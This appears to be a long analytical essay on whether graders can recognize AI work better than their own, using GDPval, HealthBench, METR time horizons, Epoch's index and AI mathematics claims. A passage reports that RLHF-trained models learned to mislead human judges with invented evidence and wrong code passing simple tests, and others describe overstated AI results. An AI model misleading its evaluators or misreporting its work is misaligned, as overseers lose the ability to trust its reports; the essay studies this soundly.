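Testing the claim that human judges fail to recognize better work requires evidence from human judges rather than audits of answer keys. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work, such as reports or spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had produced them. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

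Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of r, the probability that a grader picks the better answer. If two graders err independently and there are no ties, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 71% gives an r of about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of its comparisons, and its measured lead could not exceed about 270 Elo points.

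That estimate of r could be too high or too low. If experts in a field share the same blind spots, they will agree on wrong verdicts, and the estimate will be too high. It will be too low if experts disagree because they want different things from a report, since neither has made an error. More importantly, a grader ceiling would require r to fall as models improve, and a single agreement rate can't show whether it does.

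For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), physicians wrote criteria for good answers to 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model used these criteria to grade the answers. In a separate test, physicians received answers from AI models and tried to write better ones. They could improve on the answers of models from September 2024 but not on those of models from April 2025.

This looks like systems reaching the experts' level, at least at writing answers to health questions, but the argument about graders concerns how well physicians can judge answers. Their criteria could still be used to measure progress, since the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, earned about 60% of the points. The physicians had therefore collectively described answers well beyond what an individual physician or model could produce. People can often list what a good answer should contain without being able to write one that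 contains all of it.

The *HealthBench* criteria reward only what physicians thought to ask for. A model that noticed something all of them had missed would get no points for it, and might lose points if its advice contradicted theirs. The scores can't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to follow up on the patients, as with Manheim's example of the cancer that no doctor can see.

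### Judges who see only correct answers

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs (an AI safety research fellowship) and several other institutions showed AI judges only correct solutions to easy questions. They used the judges' verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The questions came from tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

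The judge had to say which of two solutions came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it preferred whichever solution came first. The researchers started with older models whose ability on the hard questions they already knew, and used the judge's verdicts to estimate how often it picked the stronger model for a given difference in ability. If the judge then preferred a new model to an old one in most of their pairs, the researchers could use those estimates to work out roughly how much more capable the new model was.

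The researchers measured ability on an item-difficulty scale. Every solution to the easy questions was correct, so those scores alone would give a forecaster no basis for predicting a model's ability. As a baseline, the researchers used the average ability of the older models as the prediction for every new model. Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 1.37 for this baseline and 0.26 for the judge. In units of ability, the typical error was about 1.2 for the baseline and 0.5 for the judge.

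The simple guess is easy to beat because it assumes no progress in half a year. Still, the judge's side-by-side comparisons seem to reflect something useful in the solutions, because they worked much better than two other methods. Having the judge mark each solution by itself gave an error of 1.01, and a method based on features such as length and style gave 0.86. Neither was a statistically significant improvement on the simple guess.

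It worked best in coding and cybersecurity. The error also fell in science and mathematics, but the drop was not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the error three to four times as large in every field except mathematics, where the increase could have been chance. Companies often keep this reasoning secret. Even without it, the judge did better than the simple guess on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

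The researchers then repeated the test on earlier models in science and mathematics. The judge did no better than the simple guess in four of ten cases. It did worst in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models of that half-year and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, all of which it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simplest version of the scale, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting that a model will solve 8% of questions when it solves half.

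The unfamiliar reasoning text caused at most part of the error. Hiding it from the judge cut the error to 3.37, which was still far above the error for the ordinary models, and with only five models the drop could have been chance. Anyone who had tracked progress in mathematics through the judge's verdicts would have missed most of a large jump that showed up when answers to the harder questions were scored against answer keys.

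If judges fail whenever models get too good, the error should have grown with the distance between a new model and the best older one. In the main test, the error stayed nearly flat in all four fields as that distance increased, while the errors of all the other methods grew. But a grader ceiling depends on a new model's distance from the judge, not its distance from the older models. A judge more capable than the models it compares could pass this test without having to recognize ability above its own.

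The experiment suggests that correct answers to easy questions can contain evidence of how capable a model is, so models with the same score may still differ in ways their answers reveal. It doesn't show whether human experts could detect those differences, because no people served as judges. The researchers also told the judge that both solutions were correct, so it didn't have to determine correctness, which is the hardest part of grading at the limits of one's knowledge. They measured true ability with ordinary benchmarks, so their results would also miss any progress that the answer keys and tests failed to register. Researchers could run the same test with mathematicians by giving them pairs of correct solutions, one from a late-2024 model and one from an early reasoning model, and asking which came from the stronger model.

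## How does a flattened curve make a forecast late?

Suppose the true ability of the best AI systems starts at 100 and rises by 15 points a year, so that it reaches a milestone at 190 in year 6. The graders judge accurately up to 145 but register only a third of any gain above that, so the scores match ability until year 3 and then rise by 5 points a year. The last column of the table shows a different fault. Those graders register gains in full at every level, but the answers become more persuasive each year without becoming more correct, which adds 5 points a year that don't reflect ability, from the start.

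| Year | True ability | Score under a grader ceiling | Score with polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 140 |
| 3 | 145 | 145 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 150 | 180 |
| 5 | 175 | 155 | 200 |
| 6 | 190 | 160 | 220 |

A forecaster in year 4 sees the scores but not the true ability. Under the grader ceiling, her last three scores are 130, 145 and 150. A straight line fitted to them rises by 10 points a year and reaches 190 in year 7.8, almost two years late. If she extends only the last year's gain of 5 points, she forecasts year 12. If she fits the line to years 0 to 3 and ignores the newest score, she forecasts year 6, which is correct.

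Most of the error in the year-12 forecast comes from the slope. In year 4 the score is 10 points below true ability, which accounts for eight months of the error at the true rate of progress. The other five years and four months come from extending a slope that is a third of the true one.

The forecast also gets worse as the milestone approaches. If she always uses her last three scores, she will predict year 6 in year 3, year 7.8 in year 4 and year 12 in year 5, when the milestone is one year away.

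If polish raises the scores and there is no ceiling, the scores rise by 20 points a year and the forecast is year 4.5, a year and a half early. If both faults are present, they can cancel out. Adding the polish to the capped scores gives 140, 160 and 170 for years 2 to 4. Extending the gain from year 3 to year 4 then gives a forecast of year 6, which is correct. Extending a line through all three scores gives year 5.2, which is early even though the graders are missing two thirds of recent progress.

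### When a ceiling does no harm

A grader ceiling makes a forecast late only if the forecaster fits some scores from the range where the graders miss progress and takes those scores at face value. If she knew that the graders register a third of each gain above 145, she could convert the score of 150 back to 160 and get year 6 again. But to learn that fraction, she would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the same graders.

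For the forecast to be late, the milestone also has to be defined by true ability, such as a system doing a certain job without help. If it is defined as a score of 190 from these same graders, year 12 is the correct forecast, because that is when they will award 190. Forecasts of when a model will score 90% on a test are therefore much less exposed to the problem than forecasts of when AI will be able to run a research project.

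Whether real forecasts are late for this reason depends on which curves forecasters extend. Two of the most prominent are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin thinks the benchmark deserves far less trust.

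METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

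chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, a measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the same item-difficulty curve, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of human time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of what a person does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

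*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The curve was getting steeper, with horizons doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

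When growth speeds up, a forecast based on old data will be late even if the grading is accurate. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecast based on METR's data, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Starting from 12 hours, a horizon of one working month (about 170 hours) is 14 months away at the faster rate and 29 months away at the slower one. If the faster rate continued, the older data would give the worse forecast, unlike in the worked example, where the older scores gave the better one. The forecast's author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

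### Why the readings stop at 16 hours

Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest in the set. METR's original tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

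Suppose that a model succeeds at 70% of 16-hour tasks, the longest available. Its horizon must be above 16 hours, but the exact value depends on a, how quickly success would fall on longer tasks, which can't be measured without them. The horizon is 29 hours if a is 1 and 52 hours if a is 0.5.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a reading of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster who plotted Mythos Preview and every later model at exactly 16 hours would get a flat line and a very late forecast, but only because she had treated a lower bound as a measurement. She could avoid this by leaving those models out or by using a statistical method that accepts "16 or more" as data.

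METR had run out of long tasks, which is different from reaching a grader's limit. A program scores METR's tasks, and it can score even a 100-hour task if success is clearly defined.

METR tested this in its next update, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and a 40-hour week for Astra are both roughly right, the horizon grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between the two releases, or one doubling every four months. Both numbers are rough, and Faisal's is second-hand. But once METR had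 tasks long enough to measure it, the horizon seems to have kept growing at about its old pace.

The update also included work that people had to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. For now, the simpler explanation is that the designs were bad, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A grader ceiling could eventually distort results like these.

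### The human times behind the horizon

METR's measure does depend on people for the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much errors in these lengths matter. The horizons themselves were quite uncertain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

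The doubling time matters more for forecasts. If every horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, a forecast would be about five months late at four months per doubling.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. If an unusually good engineer finishes in three days what would take a typical one a week, METR records a three-day task, and a model that can do it gets too short a horizon. This error would grow as models moved on to harder tasks, so the curve would rise too slowly and forecasts would be late. It is the closest thing in METR's data to the problem with expert graders, although it comes from timing the experts' work rather than from their judgement.

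Other evidence suggests that forecasts based on time horizons are too early. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with company data on real research tasks. He estimates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

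A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. A forecaster who mistook METR's horizons for horizons on real work would be early by that much, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. His comparison has a weakness, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, as ixbt.com (2026) notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If they now hand over harder tasks of the same length, the success rate understates progress.

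### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Capabilities Index avoids METR's shortage of hard tasks by linking many benchmarks into one scale. Its formula is also an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI estimates all three from many models' scores on many benchmarks.

To see how the linking works, suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks and the older one has a difficulty of 0. An old model that scores 50% on it has a capability of 0, and a newer model that scores 88% has a capability of 2. If the newer model also scores 50% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. A third model that scores 88% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 4. It never took the older benchmark, where it would have scored 98%, only ten points more than the second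 model.

The index has not bent downward. According to ixbt.com, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, close to what METR finds.

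At Anthropic the curve bends upwards. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

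The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see an unchanged rate of progress with a single step up at Mythos. A forecaster limited to public models may therefore predict companies' internal capabilities too late, even if every grader is perfect.

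Linking benchmarks does not remove the caps that grading errors put on scores. If wrong answer keys limit a perfect solver to 92%, the formula places it only 2.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however much better it is. A harder benchmark with an accurate answer key would let the scale continue upwards. The index hasn't levelled off so far, so forecasters who use it have no flattened curve to extend.

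However, a straight line is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people build new benchmarks to separate the current models. If each new benchmark spread its scores over a narrower range of ability, slowing progress could still look steady. The index is supposed to correct for this through α, but the correction works only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shape, which Lewis doubts. The data are also limited. They cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models were tested on a minority of the benchmarks.

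### Does ability have a unit?

Lewis objects more broadly that nobody knows what a unit of ability is, so it isn't clear what it means for ability to rise steadily. The Capabilities Index rises in roughly a straight line while METR's horizons grow exponentially, and he considers the two graphs essentially the same apart from their vertical axes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That one version change added 426 minutes, more than all earlier AI progress combined, but in doublings it was a gain of 1.3, about the same as going from 10 minutes to 25.

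This objection also applies to the time horizon. Although an hour is a real unit, an extra hour of human time doesn't necessarily always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model, and neither does a doubling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling. He found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

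If ability rose steadily, then, the horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that, even on METR's logarithmic axis and with perfect grading. A forecaster who extended the fast stretch would predict later gains too early. But the horizons Lee lists grew faster after o1 passed 30 minutes. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon is only 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, horizons have doubled every five months since o1, faster than between GPT-4 and o1.

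Lewis also doubts that acceleration. METR's shortest tasks and its longer ones come from different sets. He argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, so steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved on to them. The Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive, but it means that the same distortion may affect both curves, so one may not confirm the other.

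The worked example shows how the choice of axis affects a forecast. Without the grader ceiling, the scores for years 2 to 4 are 130, 145 and 160. On a logarithmic axis, the curve through these scores flattens even though the graders make no mistakes, because each step of 15 is a smaller percentage increase than the last. A straight line fitted to those three points reaches 190 in year 5.6, so the forecast is slightly early.

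The objection is a serious problem for anyone who infers a grader ceiling from the shape of one curve, or rules out a ceiling because the curve is straight. It matters less for comparisons that don't need a unit of ability. If graders can't tell two models apart but one beats the other in nine games out of ten, the graders have missed a difference in ability. If a forecaster says that no model will prove a certain theorem before 2030 and one does so in 2027, the forecast was three years late.

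## When nobody can check an answer, are the gains real?

Graders can make a forecast late only if they miss ability that exists. Sceptics doubt that there is much of this hidden ability, and their argument starts with how companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more common. An answer can win approval by being right, but also by sounding confident, citing evidence that the grader won't look up, or containing its mistake in a step that the grader skips. If graders caught every mistake, only right answers would win approval. But mistakes are harder to catch in answers to harder questions, so wrong answers win approval more often just as right answers become rarer. Approval can then keep rising while correctness stays the same, in which case graders overstate progress instead of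 hiding it.

Sceptics can also object that no score could count against a claim of hidden ability if rising scores count as progress and flat scores count as progress that graders can't see. For example, someone who says that a program reads scans better than any doctor, but dismisses every test because doctors designed it, has given no reason to believe the claim.

Manheim's argument avoids this problem, because following up the patients in his cancer example would show whether the program or the doctors had been right. Later checks can test the sceptics' view in the same way. The useful evidence is therefore AI work that people accepted or rejected without fully checking it, and that someone checked later.

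### Ten real advances in a hundred

A weak grader can make progress look too fast or too slow. Suppose AI systems produce 100 claimed advances in a field, of which 10 are real. The grader recognizes and passes 6 of the real ones. Her total depends on how many of the 90 false claims she also passes.

| Share of false claims passed | Real advances passed | False claims passed | Grader's count | True number |
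|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 10 |
| 4.4% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 10 |

If she accepts 15% of the false claims, she reports almost twice as much progress as there was. If she accepts 2%, she reports too little. The two errors cancel at about 4.4%, when she accepts 4 of the 90 false claims, as many as the real advances she misses. Her count is then right, but 4 of the 10 advances on her list are false.

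In general, the count is right when

false acceptance rate = (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of claims that are real and s is the share of real ones that the grader passes. If half the claims are real, this grader could accept 40% of the false ones before she overstated progress. If only one claim in a hundred is real, the limit is 0.4%, and very few graders are that careful. The sceptics' worry therefore carries most weight in fields where AI systems produce many claims and few good ones. As the systems improve, p rises, and the same grader can switch from overstating progress to understating it. With 15% false acceptance, the switch comes when 27% of the claims are real.

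For a forecast, the growth of the count matters more than its level. Suppose that a year later 20 of the 100 claims are real and the grader hasn't changed. She now passes 24 claims, 12 real and 12 false. Real advances have doubled, but her count has risen by only 23%. The count was too high in both years, but a forecaster who extrapolates its growth will still be late because it grew more slowly than real advances did.

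The forecast will instead be early if the false claims become more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human approval can cause this. They trained models to answer questions about a long text and to write short programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training increased the share of answers that people approved, but not the share that were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the wrong answers about texts included invented evidence, and some of the wrong programs passed the simple tests that people tried.

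If the grader's false acceptance rate rose by 18 points, from 15% to 33%, her count would go from 19.5 to about 36 with no new real advances. The experiment used models that are now old, and a referee with several weeks would presumably do better than someone with ten minutes. The researchers could also tell that approval no longer matched correctness because they had the right answers to compare with. The study supports the sceptics' account of how approval can mislead, but it doesn't show how large the effect is among experts who judge current models.

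### The Erdős problems

Mathematics has the best record of claims that somebody checked later. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, lists ten problems for which the model had located previously published solutions.

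The proofs in those papers were sound, but the claim that they were new was false. A referee who checked every line would have passed them. A formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, doesn't prevent this error either. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 397 with a formal proof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem was a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its Mathematical Olympiad team.

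Google DeepMind published its own system's failures along with its successes. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. An AI verifier inside Aletheia kept the answers that might be right. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's area, then quickly discarded the obvious failures, and specialists examined the rest.

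| Answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed by the AI verifier | 212 |
| Clearly right or wrong, according to the mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and on the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, in the paper's first version | 5 |

Of the 200 answers the mathematicians could judge, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were valid but pointless, because they answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't intended. Some of these questions were far too easy because of errors in the wording on Bloom's site or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia had read a technical term in a different sense from the one used on the site.

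Anyone who relied on the AI verifier would have reported around 200 solved problems instead of 13. The verifier could have understated Aletheia's success only if at least 187 of the 488 answers it rejected were good. The mathematicians didn't grade those answers, but nothing about the run suggests that so many were good.

Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether somebody had already published the solution and whether the problem was the intended one. Checking the proofs took less time. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. In their experts' opinion, none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. Feng and colleagues also find it plausible that other people proved these results years ago and didn't think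 them worth publishing.

This is good evidence that most of Aletheia's claims were wrong, but weaker evidence about what happens when a system overtakes its graders. The right expert could easily have answered any of these questions, as Feng and colleagues say. The work was therefore within the graders' abilities, and with enough time they could find what was wrong with it.

Later claims have tended to get the mathematics right but overstate its importance. Scientific American reported on an OpenAI result about the soficity problem, a question in group theory. Andreas Thom, who had worked on the problem, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". But OpenAI's press release did not account for two recent papers that had laid the groundwork, which made the advance look bigger than it was. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of preprints in which AI contributed to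 work on open problems, treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved. A forecaster who wanted to plot solved problems by year would first have to decide which claims count.

### Ten problems with known answers

Graders can check an answer more easily if they already know the solution. For the First Proof exercise of February 2026, leading mathematicians set ten problems from their own fields. At least a couple had been open for years before the setters solved them. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and published the attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, because each answer is a long argument in a specialized area, not a number.

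After experts had commented, OpenAI considered at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Outside experts had found a mistake in another attempt that the company had been confident about, and were still reviewing several others. So a team that included people who work on mathematical AI had accepted at least one false proof.

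The word "likely" matters because, even when they had a correct solution, the specialists could not check the model's answer just by comparing the two. A proof can take a different route and still be right. The attempts also don't measure the model alone, because OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked it to refine or clarify its reasoning, and passed material between it and ChatGPT for verification and formatting.

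*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, notes that First Proof grades correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Under such a scheme, the ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 would have done well on correctness and failed on attribution, while a single overall mark would not have shown which of the two went wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

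On 6 October 2026, a month after claiming a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results on open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

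The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

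The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, and all 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4%. Both figures are lower bounds on the share that contain mistakes, because few people had read the manuscripts closely. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and thought seven were relevant, but only one had a formal proof.

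The repository gives a higher share for the whole release, with about 42% of the main results proved in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs not written in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

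The formal proofs weaken the sceptics' case, because about two in five results would still stand even if every result without one turned out to be false. But Jiang and colleagues caution that when a computer accepts a proof, it confirms only that the proof establishes a particular formal statement. That statement may not capture the intended problem, and the result may not be new. In the Aletheia run, only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the right question. If OpenAI's formalized results missed the intended question as often, only about 9% of the main results would both be formally proved and address the right question. That figure is probably too low, because OpenAI selected the results it published, while Feng and colleagues counted every answer that their verifier had passed.

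The selection also prevents a direct comparison of the two error rates. Google found flaws in 68.5% of its candidates, while OpenAI withdrew less than 1% of its manuscripts. Some of that difference must reflect a better model, since Google's experts thought none of Aletheia's new results deserved a paper. But OpenAI's release omits the thousands of problems on which its model did not produce a publishable result. Nobody outside the company knows how often the model presented a wrong argument as a solution, or who filtered those arguments out. According to Mowshowitz, the prompt told the model that it was expected to solve even open problems in full, which seems likely to produce false solutions along with real ones. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

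OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises people to treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Even if every proof were right, his doubt about what the model can do by itself would remain. If researchers had quietly helped, or had run many attempts and kept the best, a forecaster would learn less about the model from the proofs.

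News reports conflict even on whether outside mathematicians have endorsed the results. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings, although the group said that the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. Settling the question may take a long time. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning to produce, but mathematicians told reporters that understanding the whole collection could take them months or years.

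### Working code, rejected papers and unused software

In programming, a test can check an answer in seconds, but only for the faults its author thought of. OpenAI's audit of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified looked mainly at repairs that fail the tests.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark to review repairs that passed its tests, made by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Roughly half of these repairs were not good enough for the maintainers to add to their software, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents also seemed to improve more slowly by the maintainers' judgement than by their test scores, though METR regards this result as only suggestive. If it holds up, forecasts that extend the trend in test scores will be too early.

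The maintainers objected to some repairs because they didn't fix the fault or broke something else, and to others because they worked but didn't meet the project's code standards. Repairs that work but miss those standards are false acceptances only for someone who wants code that can go straight into use. The agents also couldn't revise their work after the review, as a human programmer normally would.

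Research papers have no test program to check them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

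The study supports the sceptics, because someone who counted finished experiments would have called the work a success. But two papers are a tiny sample. The judges had also answered the same questions in their own way, so they were well informed but perhaps a little biased. Unlike the verdicts of the mathematicians who reviewed OpenAI's proofs, theirs could not be checked against an independent result such as a formal proof. The study can't rule out that the judges rejected good work, though it is more likely that the work was poor.

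Economic data don't require a judge. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing a little over twice as much coding per release.

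Some of the extra code may have been worthless, as the sceptics would expect. But releases could lag behind even if all the code were good, because a team that writes code faster still has to decide what to build, and then review and test the code. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. The figures are a reason for caution in forecasting economic effects from the amount of code that AI produces, but they are weaker evidence about whether the code is correct.

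### What happened to the rejected answers?

In most of these cases, people caught the mistakes. Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim almost at once, Google's specialists rejected the flawed proofs before publishing anything, and the sign error lasted a day. These cases are a good reason to discount unchecked AI claims, but they are much weaker evidence that graders seldom miss good work, because nearly all of the mistakes were false acceptances.

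False acceptances are also easier to find, because they leave a public claim that other people often have a motive to attack. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, criticized the October 2025 posts and called the episode "embarrassing". When a grader rejects a good answer, usually nobody looks at it again. An editor throws the manuscript away, or a program marks the repair as failed. Most known mistakes would therefore be false acceptances even if both errors were equally common.

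People find false rejections when they look for them, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. In its study, METR also tested how consistent the maintainers were by showing them human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers rejected almost a third of good repairs.

Google's run could have provided a similar measurement. If 2% of the 488 answers that the AI verifier rejected were correct and on target, Aletheia produced about ten good answers beyond the 13 in the paper. It would still usually be wrong, but its number of real successes would rise by about three quarters.

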